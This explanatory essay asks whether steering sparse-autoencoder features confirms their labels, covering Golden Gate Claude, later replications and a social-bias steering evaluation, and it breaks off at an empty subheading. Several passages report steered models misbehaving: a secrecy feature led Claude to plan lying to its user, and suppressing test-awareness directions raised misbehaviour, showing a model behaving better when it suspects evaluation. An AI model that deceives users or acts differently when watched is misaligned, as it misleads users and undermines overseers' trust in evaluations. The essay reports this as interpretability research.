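# Does Successful Steering Confirm What a Sparse-Autoencoder Feature Means?

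## Features, labels and what a steering test is meant to show

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to read its internal activity. That activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many features switch on for texts with an obvious common subject, such as neuroscience or bugs in computer code. Researchers give a feature a short label based on those texts.

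A label of this kind is a guess, and researchers usually check it by steering, which means forcing the feature up or down while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes as expected from the label. In the best-known case, Golden Gate Claude, the AI company Anthropic turned up a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" and its model began to describe itself as the bridge. Many researchers treat such a result as close to decisive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write in *Steering LLMs?* that successful steering "would confirm" what one may take as a feature's true label, and Tan, He and colleagues (2026) write in *SAEScientist-Bench* that the ability to steer the model's text is what "ultimately" validates the discovery of a feature. Whether steering confirms a label depends on what the label claims and on what else could have produced the same output.

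### The residual stream and the SAE

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the final vector. Steering is possible because changing the vector at one layer can affect all later layers and the next-token scores.

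Call the vector at one layer and one token $x$. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a number for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and the feature is active when it is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

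$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed vector, the feature's decoder direction, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is another learned offset. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes activation and so keeps most features at zero. Their dictionaries had about one million to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, uses a variant called JumpReLU, which also sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

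Nothing in this objective measures meaning. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds $x$ well from few parts will have found parts that matter to the model's computation. The rebuilding is also far from perfect. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, that no feature captures.

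### Where labels come from

The simplest way to label a feature is to run the SAE over a large body of text, read the passages on which the feature was most active, and write down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues took the examples they displayed from the twenty passages that activated each feature most strongly. They also sampled passages at random from bands of weaker activation, where a feature is often less consistent than at its peak.

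Nobody can read passages for millions of features, so a second language model does most of the labelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early protocol. GPT-4 is given five of the twenty text fragments that activate a feature most strongly, with each token rated from 0 to 10 for how active the feature was, and suggests a label describing when the feature fires. GPT-3.5 then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on ten more fragments, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

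Later pipelines mostly keep the same idea and change the procedure. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) shows GPT-4.1 forty top-activating examples, then has a model judge from the label which further texts activate the feature. Labelling and scoring 540 features this way cost about $50. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes top examples with weaker ones to produce a one-sentence description. Its scoring also includes harder cases, texts that don't activate the feature but do activate another with a similar decoder direction. Widely used labels can come from fairly modest models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, and reports that GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them. Jørgensen and Hansen use no labelling model and instead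 match features to the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts.

Even as a summary of the input, a label can be wrong in ways that scoring misses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about a single neuron that also applies to features. Suppose the neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The scorer uses ten excerpts, the five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The scorer can detect the mistake only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does (an invented rate), the chance of catching the mistake is about half of one percent.

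The larger limitation is that these activation scores depend only on the text the model reads, so a label can score perfectly without anyone checking what the model writes.

### Two ways to push a feature

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping. At every token they run the SAE, overwrite the feature's activation with a chosen value $v$, rebuild the vector, add the reconstruction error back, and hand the result to the next layer. Written out, most of this cancels:

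$$x' = \hat{x} + (v - f_i(x))\,d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (v - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Adding the error back ensures that the only change to the activation is a push along $d_i$. Otherwise, the model would run on $\hat{x}$, and a change in its output might come from what the SAE failed to capture. Researchers usually state $v$ as a multiple of the feature's largest activation on a reference collection of text.

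The other method skips the encoder and adds a fixed amount of the direction:

$$x' = x + c\,d_i$$

The number $c$ is the steering coefficient. Researchers often scale $d_i$ to length one first so that $c$ measures the size of the push. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the push at every token position, including those in the prompt and the formatting around it. According to Wu and colleagues, addition is a common technique, while most of Anthropic's work uses clamping.

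On a token where the feature is inactive, $f_i(x)$ is zero, so the two methods have the same effect if $c = v$. They differ where the feature is already active, but the difference can be small. With $v = 80$ and an activation of 5 (invented figures), clamping pushes by 75 and addition with $c = 80$ pushes by 80. The difference matters more when pushing downward. Clamping to zero is ablation, and it changes only tokens where the feature was active. Adding a negative multiple of $d_i$ also moves the tokens where it was inactive, to a position that no activation of the feature could have produced, because the encoder never returns a negative number.

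The encoder weights $w_i$ do not appear in the formula for additive steering, and they enter clamping only through $f_i(x)$, which is zero on most tokens. Two features with the same decoder direction and quite different encoders would therefore pass or fail an additive test together. The label, however, was based on the texts on which the feature was active, and the encoder determines which texts those are. Training links the encoder and decoder, because the SAE learned to add $d_i$ when the feature is active. This is a decent reason to expect the label and the steering effect to agree, but it does not guarantee that they will.

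### Four claims in one label

Someone who says that a feature means X may be making any of four claims:

- Detection: the feature is active when X is present.
- Output: pushing the feature yields X-related text.
- Use: the model uses the feature to deal with X in ordinary operation, when nobody is interfering.
- Content: the feature stands for X, and not for something broader, narrower or merely correlated with X.

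Labelling pipelines deal with the detection claim, which has two directions. Templeton and colleagues measured whether X is present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, but had more trouble with the converse, whether the feature is active whenever X is present. Huang and colleagues require both, so a label should cover all and only the texts that activate the unit.

Steering directly addresses only the output claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a steering success as evidence of sufficiency in a context, meaning that adding the direction was enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts and at the strength tested. This is a causal fact about the model that activating texts could not establish, however many were collected. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond consistently to something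 and still have no function.

The use claim is harder to establish. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish an internal state that carries information from one that the system actually uses. A state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still play no part in behaviour. Use may also vary with the task. Harding's criteria for representation, summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), tie use to a particular task, so a feature could be used in translation but not in arithmetic. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that establishing use requires an intervention. Steering is an intervention, but it commonly forces the feature on where it would have been inactive, and so may bypass the upstream computation that normally activates it.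 Successful steering can therefore show that activating the feature changes the model's output without showing what normally activates it.

Other interventions come closer to testing how the model itself uses a feature. Ablation removes the feature where the model had activated it. If the model then gets worse at X, the feature was necessary on those texts, though another feature might compensate on others. Huang and colleagues propose running the model on "The year after 2023 is", replacing one internal value with the value from its run on a different year, and checking whether the answer changes to match. This test uses only values that the model produced from real inputs.

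Templeton and colleagues argue that the effects of steering on the model's output are "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. Their argument has some force because they wrote the labels from activating contexts alone and then intervened in contexts where the features were inactive, so the procedure did not guarantee that the effects would match the labels. But the argument also assumes that later layers process a forced activation much as they process a natural one. That may often be true, but the steering result does not itself show it.

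*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that bears on the content claim. A model translates English into Spanish, and one neuron determines whether it writes the masculine article "el". In the training data, all doctors are male and all males are doctors, so the neuron's activations on such data fit "doctor" and "male" equally well as readings of what it represents. Steering does not distinguish the readings either, because increasing the neuron's activation produces "el" under both. Only inputs where profession and gender no longer match, such as a female doctor or a male nurse, could help. The distinction matters because under the "doctor" reading the model infers gender from a profession, while under the "male" reading it expresses gender information it already has.

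*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent, a requirement that bears on content. If a "doctor" feature fires on a nurse, the model has made an error if the feature stands for doctors, but not if it stands for medical staff. We can't tell whether it is an error until we settle what the feature stands for.

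### What a success is worth

Evidence can "confirm" a hypothesis in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes in its entry on confirmation. It can increase the hypothesis's probability, or it can leave that probability above one half or some stricter threshold. Successful steering can easily increase the probability that a feature's label is correct without raising it above that threshold.

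How much it raises the probability depends on the competition. Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its rivals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry explains, and Bayes' theorem in ratio form gives the amount:

$$\frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{label})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{rival})} \times \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

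All the numbers that follow are invented. Take a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", with one rival label, "San Francisco sights", and suppose that one of the two is right, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The test counts as a success if the steered model brings up the bridge. If the label is right, the chance of that is 0.9. But a model pushed towards San Francisco sights would often mention the bridge too, so give the rival 0.6. After a success the probability of the label is

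$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

That is a small gain from a striking demonstration. A stricter test would count steering as a success only if the model keeps to the bridge and does not bring up Alcatraz or the cable cars. If this lowers the rival's chance of passing to 0.1 and leaves the label's at 0.9, the same calculation gives the label a probability of 0.9. The improvement comes entirely from the rival's lower chance of passing.

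The probability that a label is right after a steering test also depends on its prior. Passing the looser test would raise a hasty label with a prior of 0.2 only to about 0.27, which confirms the label in the sense of making it more probable but leaves it probably wrong. Failure is informative even on this test, since it lowers a prior of 0.5 to 0.2, a larger change than success produces. Three independent successes on the looser test would raise a prior of 0.5 to about 0.77, but three prompts steered along one direction are hardly independent, so repetition helps less than that figure suggests. If a "San Francisco sights" feature produces the bridge on the first prompt, it will probably do so on the next two.

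The same reasoning applies to controls. Tan and colleagues have a model rate how relevant the steered text is to the target concept, then subtract the higher of the ratings for unsteered text and for text steered along a random direction of matched size. This addresses the possibility that any steering of that strength would have had the same effect. It doesn't help determine whether the feature means San Francisco sights rather than the bridge, because a random direction is no more likely to produce text about the sights than about the bridge.

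The calculation covers only the hypotheses that someone has thought to include. Suppose "the label is right" implies that the model uses the feature for the bridge, and add a third hypothesis: steering along the direction drives the text towards the bridge, but the model makes no use of the direction in ordinary operation. Let the label and the San Francisco hypothesis have priors of 0.4 each, and the third hypothesis 0.2. The third hypothesis has the same probability of passing the tightened test as the label, 0.9, so a success now leaves the label at about 0.62 instead of 0.9. Stricter scoring of the steered text could raise that figure to two thirds at most, by ruling out San Francisco sights altogether. It could not separate the label from the third hypothesis, because both predict the same steered text, but an ablation or a swap between real inputs might.

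## Golden Gate Claude and the other clamping demonstrations of 2024

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported the features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. Their previous study had used a one-layer model, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. They required a label to meet two conditions. The first was specificity, which is half of the detection claim. The second was influence on behaviour, which is the output claim that changing the feature's activation produces relevant behaviour.

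### From activating texts to steered answers

The team examined four features, which they labelled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. To measure specificity, they had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 activations of each feature on a rubric. The scores ranged from text with no connection to the label to text that the label cleanly identified. The strong activations all scored as highly consistent with the labels, but the weak ones fit less closely. At low levels, the bridge feature also responded to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, and the transit feature responded to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

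Anthropic's researchers also gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. Each time, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

When the researchers clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also clamped the transit feature to five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. It normally recommended walking, but the steered model said to "walk across the bridge", as quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a critical re-examination of the 2024 results.

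A fifth feature got more attention than any of these. It was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python function. Several labels could fit that, so the researchers checked the feature on other inputs. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It wasn't active on typos in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, which involve no misspelling. The researchers settled on "code error" and then steered in both directions. With the feature clamped high, the model produced an error message for correct code. With the feature clamped to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug. When the researchers also added an extra ">>>", which marks the start of a new line of code in Python, to the end of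 the prompt, the model rewrote the code with the bug fixed.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature became famous because Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described the intervention as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations and distinguished it from telling the model to play a part.

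### What the labels got right

The argument behind "compelling evidence" is easy to underrate. Labels written from activating texts alone predicted what steering would do where the features were inactive, even though the steering prompts used a chat format that the SAE's training data did not include. Steering along a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions could have changed the model's tone or grammar, or produced text about something else entirely, but it produced text about the Golden Gate Bridge, as the label predicted.

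Clamping other features also changed the model's behavior. At five times its maximum activation, a feature for unsafe code made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, and a feature for secrecy made it plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Templeton and colleagues also took seven features that had steered successfully and built a steering vector to compare with each. They made each vector from one or two positive and negative example texts, usually the same texts that had led them to the feature, and tuned the strengths by hand. The steering vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five, which included secrecy and code errors. The comparison used only features chosen because they had worked, but it suggests that finding an effective direction takes more than a couple of relevant examples.

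Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation of these results. The remaining rivals are labels close enough in meaning to share the output.

### Rival labels from the same dictionary

Templeton and colleagues list several rivals to the bridge feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features are the bridge feature itself and features for the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The bridge feature's nearest neighbours by decoder direction include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco.

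If the feature meant "San Francisco landmarks", clamping it should also bring up Alcatraz now and then. Anthropic's sample answers keep to the bridge, even mentioning its toll, which counts against this reading, but only moderately because the company chose the samples. They count similarly against "bridges", since a model pushed towards bridges in general might well choose the most famous American one, but not every time.

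The third rival interpretation, that the direction makes the Golden Gate Bridge the topic of whatever the model writes next, is harder to rule out. Every sample answer fits it as well as it fits "the model's representation of the bridge". The two interpretations differ when the bridge matters but isn't the topic. For example, the model might need the bridge to work out the quickest drive from San Francisco to Marin County without ever naming it. Removing the feature during such a question would test the difference, but adding it to a question about spending money does not.

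The criterion for success was also broad. One would expect from the activating texts that the model would talk more about the bridge. Hardly anyone would have predicted that it would claim to be the bridge, yet this counted as a success, and so would a history of the bridge's construction or a poem about fog. The behaviour only had to be "relevant", and several rival interpretations of the feature could also have accounted for that.

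The transit result is weaker evidence still. This feature activates on texts about trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. The steered answer mentioned a bridge, which is more likely if the feature means "bridges" than if it means "transit infrastructure". The steering result alone therefore favours the wrong label, and all the evidence for the broader one comes from the activating texts.

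In another case, steering with two differently labeled features had much the same successful result. Templeton and colleagues told the model to forget a word, and by default it claimed to have forgotten it, although a model of this kind cannot do so. Clamping a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. A reader shown only the answers could not have inferred either label with confidence, and "internal conflict" is not an obvious guess from a truthful answer.

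### Hand-picked features at ten times their maximum

The researchers chose the four main features because they had straightforward interpretations, and they say that the four do not represent the dictionary. That choice is reasonable for showing that interpretable, steerable features exist, but it gives no success rate. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features that were ever active. If one in a thousand of them (an invented rate) happened to steer in line with a mistaken label, there would be about 12,000 such features, far more than a paper needs for its examples. There is no reason to think that the bridge feature is one of them. But to judge how far to trust the next label, a reader also needs a count of the failures among features that were not chosen for their clarity.

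Another difficulty is that, according to Templeton and colleagues, interesting results typically required clamping features to values outside the range observed on the SAE's training data. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum observed activation. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever. They suspect that large values are necessary because clamping changes only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together.

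If that is right, it complicates the label. Normally a group of features would together do what one feature does at ten times its maximum, and "Golden Gate Bridge" might describe the contribution of the group better than that of any member. The geometry points the same way. Pushing the activations by an amount $v$ along the direction $d_i$ also moves them along a neighbouring direction $d_j$, by

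$$v \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two and both have length one. Suppose the cosine is 0.3 and the two features have similar maxima (again invented figures). Then clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum shifts the activations along the neighbour's direction by three times that neighbour's maximum. The later layers read the whole vector, not the SAE's list of features, so they receive a strong push towards the neighbour as well. At a natural activation the same overlap would be at most 0.3 of the maximum, and perhaps too small to matter.

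So "surgical" accurately describes the intervention, since the researchers changed only one number in the SAE's list, but it less accurately describes the effect on the rest of the model. Clamping also produced content that the feature's label didn't cover. Clamping a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemnation of itself for writing it.

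### Why the code-error result is stronger

A simpler explanation of the bridge demonstration may be that the direction mostly raises the scores of words like "Golden", "Gate" and "bridge", and the model continues coherently after writing one of them. This would explain most of the output, which consists largely of the words in the label.

It explains much less of the code-error result. A direction that raised the scores of error-related words would explain the invented error message. Pushed the other way, it would suppress such a message, but the model would still have to write something else. The model wrote the output that the program would have given without the bug. That output isn't in the label and depends on the particular program in the prompt, so the model had to work it out from the code while ignoring the bug. Damage to the model's processing is an even worse explanation, because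 damage seldom produces the right answer to a different problem.

A defender of the word-score account can reply that the repaired output was simply the model's second choice after the error message. This is possible, and it would be enough to explain the negative clamp result. The rewritten code is harder for that account to explain, because the model went back and corrected the faulty line as well as leaving out the error report. Templeton and colleagues warn that this rewriting is sensitive to the details of the prompt, so it gives the argument some support but isn't sufficient alone.

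The order of the work also matters. Tests in other programming languages, on English typos and on division by zero had already ruled out the obvious alternative interpretations of the code-error feature before anyone steered with it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had no comparable series of tests.

Both kinds of test leave it unclear whether "code error" means that the code contains a mistake or that it is going to crash. The feature's strongest examples include a function named "thisFunctionCrashes" and code that divides by zero inside what looks like a test of error handling, where the crash seems deliberate. To tell the two readings apart, one could compare a program that raises an error on purpose with one that runs to the end but prints the wrong number because of a bug. The published steering examples do not include this comparison.

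A large negative clamp also doesn't establish how the model ordinarily uses a feature, since no natural input produces a negative activation. The same paper has better evidence of ordinary use for other features. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less likely "Sacramento" became relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. These labels predicted when removing a feature would change the answer's likelihood and when it would have little effect, without pushing any activation beyond its natural range.

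The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. It is also a reason for caution about labeling features by their activations, since only three of the ten most active features on the Bryant prompt were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

### Coffee, coffins and soccer

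Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they repeated the work on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for each of its 32 layers. They first reproduced the basic result. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Increasing its activation changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and decreasing it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Steering with features for sadness, hypothetical phrasing and lists also had effects that matched their labels.

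Then they looked for failures and easily found them. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on photographic exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

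In these cases steering worked but the label was wrong. The effect of steering matched the texts that activated the feature, but the automated labeller had misdescribed those texts. Steering helped reveal this only because the researchers had already noticed the odd activations and picked a prompt about a funeral. A prompt about breakfast would probably have seemed to confirm the wrong label for the "coff" feature, since suppressing "coff" also suppresses "coffee".

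Other failures were of steering itself:

| Feature label | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | Favourite sport | Baseball | Soccer at coefficient 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | Favourite drink | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea first at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Example of a bird | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

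These coefficients are not multiples of the feature's maximum activation, so they aren't comparable to the tenfold clamp on the bridge feature. The tennis result may mean only that a weak push changed which sport the model named when several were about equally likely. Steering with a random direction of equal size would show whether the soccer result depended on the tennis feature. The robin result is harder to explain away, because the robin remained while the steering strength rose fivefold.

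The re-examination also bears on the problem of telling a feature from its neighbours. Layer 18 alone had five features with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly each feature responded to each list. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. One feature, labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of poison". If the texts that activate these five features cannot distinguish them, a steered sentence about coffee is unlikely to.

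These are also only examples, as the three philosophers acknowledge. They ran short continuations with a fixed random seed on a much smaller model, with a different SAE and a different labelling model, and they deliberately looked for failures. Their cases show that a sensible-looking label can't be taken on trust, but they don't show that the bridge label is wrong. They don't report a failure rate, just as the 2024 paper doesn't report a success rate. They recommend asking less about what a feature represents and more about what reliably happens when someone manipulates it. That may be good advice for controlling a model, but it leaves open whether the label is true.

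### The controls that Anthropic added later

Anthropic's follow-up on social bias, published later in 2024, measured the side effects of steering across a set of features. The company's interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026 added other checks, though several steer with representations closely related to SAE features rather than SAE features themselves.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose sparse features stand in for the model's neurons. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not revise a label to fit a surprising output. They also predicted what should stay the same. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but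 left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but had little effect on the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

An even stricter test used rhyming verse. The model appeared to plan the rhyme word "rabbit" at the line break, before writing the second line. The researchers suppressed the features for the planned words and activated one for "green", one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. A direction that simply promoted the word "green" should also have had some effect when activated closer to the end of the line.

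When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on features, they hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees some of the agreement between predicted and observed effects on other features, so for validation they put most weight on changes in the model's output. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a control that the bridge demonstration lacked, a comparison with random features steered at the same strength. The researchers tested whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Without steering, on 100 prompts designed to tempt it into misbehaving, the model said it suspected a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting directions related to this suspicion made the model voice it less, and some of them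 raised misbehaviour to as much as 8 or 9%. Steering with ten random SAE features produced no misbehaviour and smaller drops in voiced suspicion. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters and that disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result.

It gives less support to the labels. Anthropic's researchers raise a rival explanation, that each direction might mix a representation of being tested with one of ethical conduct, in which case inhibiting it would weaken both. They think this unlikely because the features' activating texts do not seem to be about ethics. But that reasoning relies on the activating texts, which steering was supposed to check. The researchers also looked for signs that the model uses these features without steering, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version. Among responses in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, the features'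 activations predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested a graded prediction instead of relying on a single striking output. They computed steering vectors for 171 emotion words from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text, and checked the vectors on separate documents. Next they had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and measured how closely each vector's activation correlated with its preferences. They then steered the model on half of the activities and kept the other half as controls. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference predicted the size and sign of its steering effect, with $r = 0.85$. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's preference score by 212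 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

That pattern is far less likely to arise by chance across 35 directions than a single success like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But the preference test uses only one scale, from wanted to unwanted, so a vector for general pleasantness might do as well as one for bliss. The test supports the claim that the vectors carry something good or bad that the model uses in choosing, but the more specific emotion labels depend on the other evidence.

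Unsteered controls also matter when a model reports on its own state. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues inserted concept vectors into models and asked whether they detected anything. The models detected a moderate share of the insertions and never reported one when nothing had been inserted. Without those controls, a model that tends to answer yes could appear to be detecting insertions.

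Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company presents as preliminary work, provides the most direct check on the 2024 inference. It describes two features in Claude that were both active on the word "green", had similar activating texts and raised the scores of similar words. When the researchers asked about the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to red, but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

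They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one steered the model on a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A perfect score is 0, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the activating texts, which researchers use to write labels, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. With information about which later features each candidate connects to and which words it promotes, Opus scored 0.355. They made the groups difficult on purpose, and a feature as distinctive as the bridge feature would be easier to pick out.

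## Twenty-nine social-bias features tested for off-target effects

The clamping demonstrations of May 2024 used prompts on which each feature's effect could easily appear, and nobody measured what else changed in the model. That October, Esin Durmus and colleagues tested 29 features in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on a fixed set of evaluations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports the results for every feature on every evaluation. Most of the questions have little to do with most of the features' labels, so this design can catch off-target effects, meaning changes in behaviour that a feature's label does not predict.

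### Four evaluations and a safe range

The features came from the largest of the 2024 dictionaries, and most had labels about social bias or politics. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists them all. Some labels refer to a prejudice, such as ageism or sexist beliefs. Others refer to a political position, such as left-wing ideology or opposition to abortion, or to the absence of one, such as impartiality. A few are less closely related to bias or politics, including agreement, refusal and Asian food.

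The researchers steered by addition, on the tokens of both the question and the answer. They tested nine values of the coefficient, which they call the steering factor, from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. Two of the evaluations measure general ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and PubMedQA has questions about biomedical research. A third, BBQ, has questions about people from different social groups and measures how far the model's answers follow stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, gender identity and religion. The fourth has questions that a language model wrote to elicit opinions on abortion and immigration.

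MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern. All 29 features shared this "sweet spot", which surprised the researchers, and the bias results below use factors within it. The researchers also had the model complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six versions, some with "she" and one with "he". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at factor 5, it wrote a single version with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At factor 12, outside the sweet spot, it no longer mentioned the nurse and wrote about men in elementary teaching.

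### Predicted and unpredicted effects

Several features had effects that matched their labels. Raising the steering factor for the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the left-wing feature lowered it by 47. The left-wing feature also cut anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost none. A feature for multiple perspectives, at factor 5, lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, with larger falls for age (17%) and disability (7%), while BBQ accuracy stayed about the same. A feature for neutrality and impartiality tended to reduce bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered BBQ accuracy. The broad effects of these last two features are not off-target, because a neutrality feature ought to act on many subjects.

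Other effects fit the labels less well. The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The pro-life feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised them by only 3.9. Someone guessing from the immigration answers alone which of these two features concerned immigration would pick the pro-life feature.

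Some of this could be noise. Anthropic's researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers per question and say that this limits their ability to detect subtle effects. If the model is evenly split on a question, ten samples give a standard error of about 16 points. Averaged over a hypothetical 200 questions, the error falls to about one point, which could obscure a change of 3.9 points but could hardly produce one of 21.6. The age result has a different weakness, because it is one of 261 pairs of features and BBQ categories (29 times nine). Even if steering affected none of them, about 13 would pass the usual 5% significance test. Repeating the test on new questions would show whether this result was due to chance.

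The comparison between the pro-life and immigration features also assumes that a factor of 5 steers both equally strongly. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) report in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* that some directions change a model a lot at small scales, while others do little until the scale is large. They therefore scaled each direction until the model's prediction error had risen by the same amount. Anthropic's researchers used the same factors throughout, so the immigration feature's weak effect may partly reflect weak steering, though that would not explain the pro-life feature's effect on immigration.

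### A label can name a topic without a direction

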